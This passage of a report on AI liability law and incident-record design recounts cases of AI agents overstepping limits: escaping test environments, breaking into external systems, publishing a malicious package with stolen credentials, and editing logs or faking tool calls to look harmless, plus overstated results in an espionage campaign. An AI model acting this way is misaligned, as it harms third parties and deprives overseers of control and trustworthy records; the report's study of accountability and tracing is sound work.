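Suppose the boiler firm is in the EU and the CRM company launches its AI agent there in 2027. If the agent is defective, the CRM company owes the customer the full amount as the agent's manufacturer, and the office manager's mistake doesn't reduce what it owes. The laboratory is also liable if its model is a defective component, unless it proves that the defect came from the CRM company's design or instructions. The boiler firm only used the product, so it owes nothing under the Directive, although it might under national negligence law.

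Proving the defect would be the hard part. The CRM company would argue that nobody is entitled to expect a contact list to protect them from a faulty boiler. It could also deny any obvious malfunction, since the delete command worked. The presumption for technically complex cases might help the customer more, but the customer would still have to show that a defect was likely.

The Directive compensates only natural persons, and it doesn't cover data used for professional purposes. So PocketOS could not have claimed for its database, nor Hugging Face for the break-in, even if both incidents had happened in the EU after the Directive's start date. Most of the known losses from the 2026 incidents fell on businesses, which would have to rely on contracts or national law.

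A second EU law would have helped people suing for harm caused by someone's fault. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the European Commission's 2022 proposal included a rebuttable presumption of causation and would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it foresaw no agreement, as EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports. The Commission left open whether to present a revised version.

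American courts traditionally distinguish manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its intended design, from design defects, where the design itself is unsafe. Manufacturers are liable for manufacturing defects however careful they were, while design claims usually involve weighing risks against benefits, much as negligence claims do. Herbosch would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make it easier to hold the laboratory liable if its model had learned too little about businesses that see customers only every three years. But the comparison is strained, because a manufacturing defect usually affects a few items, while every copy of a model comes from the same training data.

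### Strict liability for AI agents

People who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger must pay for any resulting injuries, even if they took every reasonable precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil wants courts to treat the development of frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity of this kind. The rule covers foreseeable harms that come from what makes the activity dangerous, so it might not cover harm caused by a misunderstanding of the word "inactive".

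Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, which a Senate committee held for further study in March 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). His example is an AI agent told to start a profitable internet business, which sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides the evidence from its user. The victims might be unable to name any precaution that would have prevented the harm. Weil thinks the model's developer should pay if the user and any intermediaries are innocent.

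The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) takes the same approach. It would make a developer liable, regardless of its care, if an AI system causes an injury by doing something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human did it. If the tort requires a state of mind, the court would presume that the system had it if a person acting in a similar way would have. The developer could rebut this presumption, but not by arguing that AI systems can't have mental states. BillTrack50 (2026) listed the bill as still in committee in the spring.

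In the boiler firm's case, the court would compare the AI agent with a human clerk. A clerk who deleted 1,140 contacts without asking what "inactive" meant would probably be negligent, so the laboratory might have to pay. But the comparison is awkward because a clerk working through the records one by one would have had many chances to notice the inspection reminders.

The laboratory is also not liable if the harm resulted from negligence by the office manager or the CRM company. The customer would then have to sue the negligent party under the ordinary rules. In practice, the customer would sue everyone at once, and each defendant would try to show that someone else was at fault. So although the bill imposes strict liability on the developer, the court must still examine what the user and intermediaries intended and how careful they were.

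### Offences of failing to prevent a crime

Under the British "failure to prevent" model, a company is guilty if someone associated with it commits a specified crime, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures (BIICL's *The Future of Corporate Liability*). Jeremy Horder, who put together the bribery version, borrowed from food-safety law, under which companies can be guilty of letting contaminated food through without adequate checks (Corporate Crime Reporter's *Jeremy Horder on the Failure to Prevent Corporate Crime*).

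The offence of failing to prevent fraud came into force on 1 September 2025, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Failure to Prevent Fraud Offence* (2026). The offence, set out in section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, applies only to large organisations, defined as those that meet at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet above £18 million and more than 250 employees. Prosecutors don't have to show that any senior manager knew about the fraud.

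Prosecutors still have to find a dishonest person. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a listed company whose AI system drafts an announcement that a project has become a profitable contract. The finance director knows that the contract is unsigned, but approves the announcement to raise the share price and expects people to blame the software if anyone questions it. A court could find the director dishonest and the company guilty. If the software had published the same announcement without anyone reading it, prosecutors might have no fraud on which to base a case.

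At the boiler firm, nobody committed fraud and the firm is too small, so the offence doesn't apply. Even if the firm were convicted, the fine would go to the state, not the customer.

Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, proposes a form of criminal liability that does not require a guilty person. Prosecutors would prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company developed and deployed it. The company would avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions. Slabe describes this as essentially negligence with the burden of proof reversed.

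If the customer's illness met the threshold, the CRM company would have to defend its approval settings in a criminal court. The company deployed the agent, but the laboratory trained the model, so a judge would first have to decide whether building an agent around another company's model counts as "developing" it. The offence fits OpenAI's tests better, because OpenAI both trained and ran the models, and Slabe's definition of deployment includes internal use.

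### What intent still does

Intent still matters under all of these rules, because misuse and accidents call for different remedies. If a stranger plants a note to steal the boiler firm's customer list, the CRM company needs better filters and the police need to find the stranger. If the manager's wording leads the software to delete prepaid customers, the software needs to have the manager define "inactive" first. A court might find the product defective in both cases without identifying which problem to fix.

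Ayres and Balkin can reply that their approach leaves deliberate wrongdoers liable for what they intended. A company that has to pay for both intended and unintended harm also has a reason to learn which is more common. But it has less reason to publish what it finds, and a claimant who can win without proving anyone's motive may never investigate motive.

Intent also helps to set punishment. Slabe argues that damages only move money between two parties, whereas a conviction publicly condemns what the company did. That condemnation would mean less if careful companies received it too, which is one reason he includes a defense for them. Weil would instead base extra damages on risk, so that a company whose AI system narrowly avoided a catastrophe would pay for more than the harm it caused. By his estimate, these damages could account for a catastrophe 1,000 times larger than the maximum insurable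 harm if there were 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, but only ten times larger if there were ten. This approach avoids the question of intent, but courts would have to estimate the chance and size of disasters that have never happened.

The most practical objection is that strict liability may fall on someone who couldn't have prevented the harm. The laboratory, for example, had never heard of the boiler firm or its prepaid inspections. Gilrein (2026), testifying for the industry group TechNet, objected that the Rhode Island bill would create open-ended liability that developers would find hard to predict, reduce or insure against.

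A large laboratory couldn't know about the inspections, but it could train its model to ask before an irreversible deletion, which weakens its excuse. The objection is stronger for a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model. H 8052 includes such a company in its definition of "developer" but also describes those who fine-tune a model as intermediaries, so it's unclear which rule would apply.

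Strict liability could also discourage useful products. Weil thinks that if a product's benefits exceed its risks, customers will pay a price that covers the damages. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because some benefits go to people who aren't customers. If an AI agent finds a flaw in free software, all its users are safer, but the agent's developer can't charge them all. Making the developer pay for every harm could therefore stop some work that does more good than damage.

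These objections apply more strongly to some cases than to others. OpenAI chose the models, the safeguards and the test conditions before the Hugging Face break-in, so strict liability would have fallen on a company directly involved. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) favours different rules for different uses and harms, which would let courts treat a laboratory's own hacking tests more strictly than a mistake in a customer list.

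Ramakrishnan also warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching its own records, and each one it found could have led to a claim under strict liability. A defense based on reasonable precautions would give a company more reason to search, since looking for past failures is one of those precautions, although the results could still help a prosecutor. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability is not enough, and that regulators or independent experts need the power to check whether developers are investigating these risks properly.

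## How could an incident record show divided intent and cause?

If regulators or independent experts check a developer's investigation, they will need a form for recording their findings. A form with one box for cause and one for intent would lose most of those findings. Several groups have designed schemes specifically for AI agents that describe the software's behaviour in more detail than the older databases do, but none has a separate entry for what each person or company wanted.

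### Schemes built for agents

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogue 487 events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, from court filings to security advisories, and merged 115 duplicates. Every record needs a source that someone has opened and a word-for-word quotation from it. They mark a field as missing if the source doesn't establish that fact.

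The registry's field for causal role has four values: the agent acted (380 records), the AI was the target (69), a person acted on the AI's output (36), or someone merely drew out a response (two). Another field shows whether a real party suffered harm. Replit's deletion of a live database counts as real harm. The email attack on Microsoft's Copilot counts only as a demonstration, because researchers carried it out and no customer is known to have lost data.

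The closest thing to an intent field is the category "safety failure", for events that no adversary triggered. It covers 92 records, 87 of which involved real harm. At the boiler firm, it would separate the office manager's vague instruction from the stranger's planted note. It would help less in the Hugging Face case, where no outsider interfered but the agents pursued an aim that nobody had given them.

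Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the registry's page, warns that its counts depend on who publishes rather than on who gets attacked. Kumar and colleagues also disclose, as a conflict of interest, that their employer sells security products for agents.

METR measures how badly an agent departed from its user's wishes. The June 2026 version of its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases: 18 from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two that companies shared anonymously. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond its intended scope. Twenty-five cases involve both.

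Applying the word "knowingly" requires judging the agent's state of mind before any scoring starts. Claude Opus 4.7 does part of the scoring, even though seven of the cases involve that model. Overreach is measured against the user's intention, so the espionage campaign would score low because the harm came from what its users wanted, which Claude largely carried out.

Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three groups, which apply to the boiler firm like this:

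- **System factors** are features of the agent that stay the same across uses, such as the CRM company's system prompt.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular task, such as the manager's vague wording and the agent's permission to delete.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. Taking "inactive" to mean "no contact for 24 months" is an error of understanding.

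In the framework, "cognitive" describes flaws that anyone can see in an agent's output, without assuming a human-like mind. Its one test case was the Copilot attack. The main question was whether Copilot failed to recognise the planted instructions as hostile or recognised them and obeyed anyway, and public information did not settle it.

Lemieux and Abouzeid record that kind of doubt by rating their confidence in who acted separately from their confidence in why, for each of the 18 incidents they coded. Their summary groups the incidents into 16 rows. Confidence that an AI agent acted is high in 13 rows, but confidence in the explanation is high in only one, a set of economic experiments on price-fixing in which researchers could change the conditions and compare results. Both ratings are low for the blog post attacking the Matplotlib volunteer.

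A single confidence level would hide this pattern. But Lemieux and Abouzeid left out incidents that humans directed, so their ratings don't cover cases where a person's purpose is clear and the software's role is disputed.

### One row for each party

The record below is a synthesis that no database uses. It has one row for each person or organisation that contributed to the harm, and its six entries come from questions that courts and philosophers already ask:

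- **Goal**: what the party wanted to happen. Criminal law asks this to establish purpose.
- **Instruction given**: what the party told the agent to do, which matters for a legal agent's actual authority and for crimes committed through someone who doesn't know the facts.
- **Authority granted**: the access the party gave, deliberately or by mistake.
- **Knowledge at the time**: what its people had seen before the harm. This helps to separate recklessness from negligence.
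- **Power to prevent**: what the party could have done differently, which is where a negligence claim usually starts.
- **Causal contribution**: whether the harm would have happened without the party or, if there were more causes than the harm needed, whether the party belonged to a sufficient set.

The AI agent has its own row, which contains only observed behaviour: what it did, what it had read, what it wrote, and what changed its behaviour in later tests. People who disagree about whether software can have intentions could still agree on the contents of that row.

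The coder also records the evidence for each entry and a confidence level. "High" means direct evidence with no plausible competing explanation. "Medium" means the word of one interested party, or evidence that fits more than one explanation. "Low" means little more than a guess. If the coder finds no evidence, they write "unknown" instead of leaving the entry empty.

### The espionage campaign

Almost everything in this first example comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), so "high" here assumes that Anthropic described its logs accurately.

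| Party | Goal | Instruction given | Authority granted | Knowledge at the time | Power to prevent | Causal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Steal data. *High: choice of targets, stolen data* | Small technical tasks, presented as defensive tests. *High: prompts* | Tools, through software they built around Claude. *High: logs* | Knew they had no permission. *High: false cover story* | Could stop at four to six decision points. *Medium: Anthropic's estimate* | Necessary. *High: they started and directed the attack* |
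| Anthropic | Provide a coding agent. *High: public product* | General training and rules against misuse. *High: public documents* | Ordinary use of Claude Code. *High: account records* | No known warning before mid-September. *Medium: its own account* | Could detect misuse sooner. *Medium: inference* | Supplied the tool, though the attackers might have found another. *Medium: inference* |

The row for Claude would record that the model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work and overstated some results. Confidence in the percentage is medium because outside researchers doubted it and couldn't check it.

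The title of the summary in the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* describes how a state-linked operator "uses" Claude Code for "autonomous" espionage. Both words can be right, though they seem to conflict. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the policy institute IAPS, notes that people gave direction and oversight while Claude carried out most operations by itself. The table lists the goal and the decisions under the attackers and the labour under Claude.

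The record should rate confidence in the attackers' identity separately, because their purpose is clearer. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's claim that the Chinese state backed the attackers, so a coder should enter "medium" for identity.

### The package upload

In the second example, everyone knows which model acted and who ran it, but they dispute why it acted. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, during a security test that the testing firm Irregular had built for Anthropic.

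| Party | Goal | Instruction given | Authority granted | Knowledge at the time | Power to prevent | Causal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Measure hacking ability. *High: test design* | Find the flag, with no limit on where to look and a false statement that there was no internet access. *High: prompt* | Use of the model without its product safeguards. *High: test settings* | Unaware of the open connection. *Medium: its own account* | Could check the connection, watch the logs and state the scope. *High: its own review* | Necessary. *High: it ran the test* |
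| Irregular | Provide a realistic exercise. *Medium: its role* | Fictional documents naming a package that didn't exist. *High: transcript* | An open internet connection, by mistake. *High: configuration* | Unaware of the open connection. *Medium: Anthropic's account* | Could isolate the environment and watch the logs. *High: Anthropic's review* | Necessary. *High: no connection, no upload* |
| PyPI | Distribute software. *High: public service* | None. *High: transcript* | An account, opened with a disposable email address. *High: transcript* | No known warning before the upload. *Medium: Anthropic's account* | Could block that email provider. *Medium: inference* | Necessary for this route. *Medium: the model might have found another* |

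Anthropic has published the transcript, so outsiders can check several of these entries. They can't check what either company knew about the connection.

Irregular's "authority granted" entry would also prevent a mistake in the OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). Its AI-generated summary combines OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases and says both companies' agents "escaped controlled environments", as if they had done the same thing for the same purpose. OpenAI's agents broke out through a software flaw, whereas Anthropic's models used a connection that someone had left open.

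Mythos 5's row would have changed over the summer:

| Entry | 30 July 2026 | 9 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Published the package, which ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them to enter a company's systems. *High: transcript* | Unchanged, with more detail. *High: transcript* |
| Written reasoning | Noted that publishing on the real internet would be wrong, then concluded that this internet was simulated. *High: transcript* | Also noted several times that its next step would work whether or not the target was real. *High: transcript* |
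| Behaviour in tests | Unknown | Stood down only after unambiguous evidence that the target was real. *Medium: re-runs* |
| Explanation | A mistaken belief. *Low: the model's own statements* | Biased reasoning and recklessness. *Medium: several methods, one interested investigator* |

In July Anthropic already thought the model had gone further than it ideally should have. The model needed a phone number to get an email address, and it looked for money to pay for one. Even so, Anthropic treated it as established that the model mistakenly believed the environment was staged. A coder who had to name the evidence for that belief would have found only the model's written reasoning, in which it argued, among other things, that a calendar date in 2026 proved the staging.

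The September findings would also change Anthropic's row. In July its contribution was mainly the prompt, the missing checks and the choice of partner. If the model was prone to biased reasoning, the way Anthropic trained it becomes another possible contribution. Anthropic looked for a root cause in the model's training and didn't find one, so confidence in that entry should be low.

A database with only two labels might have recorded "AI, unintentional" on both dates, without showing that Anthropic had withdrawn its explanation. Sidhu and colleagues recommend linking initial, follow-up and final reports under one identifier, and marking each answer as known, estimated or unknown. A coder could then have marked the July explanation as "under review" by 31 August, when Anthropic announced a deeper analysis in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). METR's investigation may lead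 to another version.

### Who holds the evidence

A coder with only press reports could fill in few of these entries. The level of access each agent's tools had is unknown for all 487 records in Kumar and colleagues' registry, and for 390 of them the sources don't show whether a safeguard held. Completing the full record is therefore realistic only for incidents whose investigators had access to the following material.

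| Evidence | What it helps to establish | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and user's prompts | Instructions | The deployer, the user and the company hosting the model |
| Log of tool calls and results | The agent's behaviour and causal contributions | The deployer; the victim has its own server logs |
| Permissions and credentials | Authority granted | The user and the tool provider |
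| Staff messages, alerts and decisions | Knowledge and power to prevent | The company concerned |
| Link from the agent to its owner | Whose row to fill in | The company hosting the model |

Some of this material is deleted quickly. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after a detected breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers can arrange for it to keep nothing. Anthropic found its January 2026 incident in August because it had kept the transcripts of its own tests. If an ordinary customer's agent had done the same thing without being detected, the transcript might have been gone by March. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for risky uses, such as agents that spend money, but longer storage also means more private data that could be stolen or misused.

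Logs can also be wrong. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that in the UK AI Security Institute's test, an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. METR found agents experimenting with fake tool calls in about 7 percent of the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. None of the 44 cases in METR's June catalogue involved an agent that effectively erased its logs, but in October METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as closely as they protect their most critical security systems. Evidence from a log that the agent could edit deserves a lower confidence level than evidence from one it couldn't access.

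Much of the evidence belongs to the company under investigation. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that, as far as they know, everyone who has examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. Without one, the record's "knowledge at the time" column will mostly contain what companies choose to disclose.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

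All this assumes that investigators know whose agent it was. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 automated actions from the break-in, according to The Decoder, but when it disclosed the attack it didn't know which model had carried them out. It learned that OpenAI was responsible only after OpenAI noticed strange activity in its own network.

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, explain why this is hard. The victim sees the agent's actions but not the account behind them. The company hosting the model sees the account and the text going in and out, but not what the agent does elsewhere. They propose connecting the two with a "canary", a distinctive piece of content that the agent will read:

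1. An authorised investigator, such as a platform's abuse team, puts the canary where the agent will find it. In a support chat, it could be an invented reference code.
2. The agent passes the code to its language model as part of its input.
3. The investigator gives the hosting company the code and a narrow time window.
4. The company searches its logs and finds the matching session and account.

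An attacker could filter out odd codes or paraphrase everything before the model sees it. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use canaries based on meaning, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone in a phone call. Removing these also removes information that the agent needs for its task. In tests on agents that communicate, browse the web and carry out cyberattacks, they report near-perfect detection with simple codes when nobody tried to evade them. Canaries based on meaning gave reliable results even against attempts at evasion.

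Searching a hosting company's logs to trace an agent would help most while the agent is still active, as in a long-running scam. It is less useful for a break-in that someone discovers months later, unless the agent happened to read something distinctive and the logs still exist. It can't trace an agent whose owner runs the language model privately, because no hosting company has a log to search. The Matplotlib agent's operator had switched between several companies' models, so an investigator might have had to ask each company.

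Tracing an agent identifies an account, which may be in a false name or belong to someone whose password was stolen. The owner could be the attacker, a careless user or the victim of a planted instruction. Tracing shows which row of the record to fill in, but the entries for the owner's goal and knowledge need other evidence.

### Would coders agree?

More fields give coders more chances to disagree. The package record has 18 entries, six for each of three parties. If two coders had a 90 percent chance of agreeing on each entry, independently of the others, they would agree on all 18 about 15 percent of the time (0.9<sup>18</sup> ≈ 0.15).

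The registry's question about causal role is simple, but Kumar and colleagues marked the answer as debatable in 113 of their 487 records. The share of agent-acted records with real harm could range from 27 to 42 percent, depending on how they resolved those cases. They report no measure of agreement between reviewers because the second reviewer could see the first one's labels.

Nobody appears to have tested how well coders agree when a record has a row for each party. Agreement might be better than the 15 percent suggests, because "What did the prompt tell the agent to do?" is easier to answer than "Was the harm intentional?" Separate rows would also show which entry coders disagree about, so that other people could investigate it, whereas a single intent label doesn't show whose intent they disagree about.

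The long form would still work poorly for counting trends across thousands of cases. A database could keep its short labels for every incident and add the long form only when an investigation has produced enough evidence. It would also need a new rule that each short intent label must name the party it describes.

### Would the record prejudge a court case?

A public entry under "knowledge at the time" could be cited in a lawsuit. In California's suit against OpenAI, a coder who wrote that the company "ignored" signs of its agents' escape would be deciding a question that the court may have to answer. The coder should instead record what happened, for instance that staff on call on 27 June advised there was no need to stop a test run, and leave lawyers to argue about what those staff understood.

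The choice of columns influences readers even when the wording is careful. A list of things PyPI could have done makes PyPI look partly at fault, although it had no part in the test and its security systems removed the package. Lemieux and Abouzeid face the same problem when they assign duties of prevention to developers, testing partners, operators and platforms. They caution that the ability to prevent a harm doesn't establish a legal duty to prevent it, least of all for a victim. A database should attach that caution to the "power to prevent" column and have no column for liability or blame.

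Readers could also mistake the confidence levels for legal findings. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. A "high" confidence rating in a database doesn't automatically meet either standard, because nobody has cross-examined the witnesses.

### Blame and willingness to report

The most serious objection is that companies will stop reporting incidents if each report becomes a list of their failings. In July, the two victims that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the break-ins, so the public might never have heard of the break-ins without its disclosure. Anthropic described its approach as a "blameless postmortem", a common practice in software engineering in which a team looks for weaknesses in the system instead of people to blame.

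American aviation has had a formal version of this since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can send confidential reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which removes names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The reports are good for finding hazards, but as Kumar and colleagues note, NASA warns that they can't show how often something happens or whether it is becoming more common.

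AI companies may report more incidents if they have similar protection. The two incidents that companies shared anonymously with METR might otherwise have stayed private. But a record without names is less useful when responsibility is divided, because readers need to know whether the party that gave the instruction also controlled the permissions. A database could publish roles, such as "developer" and "testing partner", and keep the names in a confidential version for investigators.

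A company that writes a blameless account of its own incident can favour itself. In its July report, Anthropic accepted responsibility for the fixes but put little blame on its models, which suited it as the company selling them. Aviation reduces this risk by having NASA, rather than the airline, receive and analyse the reports.

The aviation waiver of penalties excludes deliberate violations, crimes and accidents, so someone must still decide whether the person acted on purpose. Under a similar rule for AI, a company that left a connection open by mistake would have a good claim to protection, and the people behind the espionage campaign would have none. OpenAI's restart of its tests on 7 July would be harder to classify, because the company deliberately restarted them after several warnings, but nobody has shown that it wanted the break-in.
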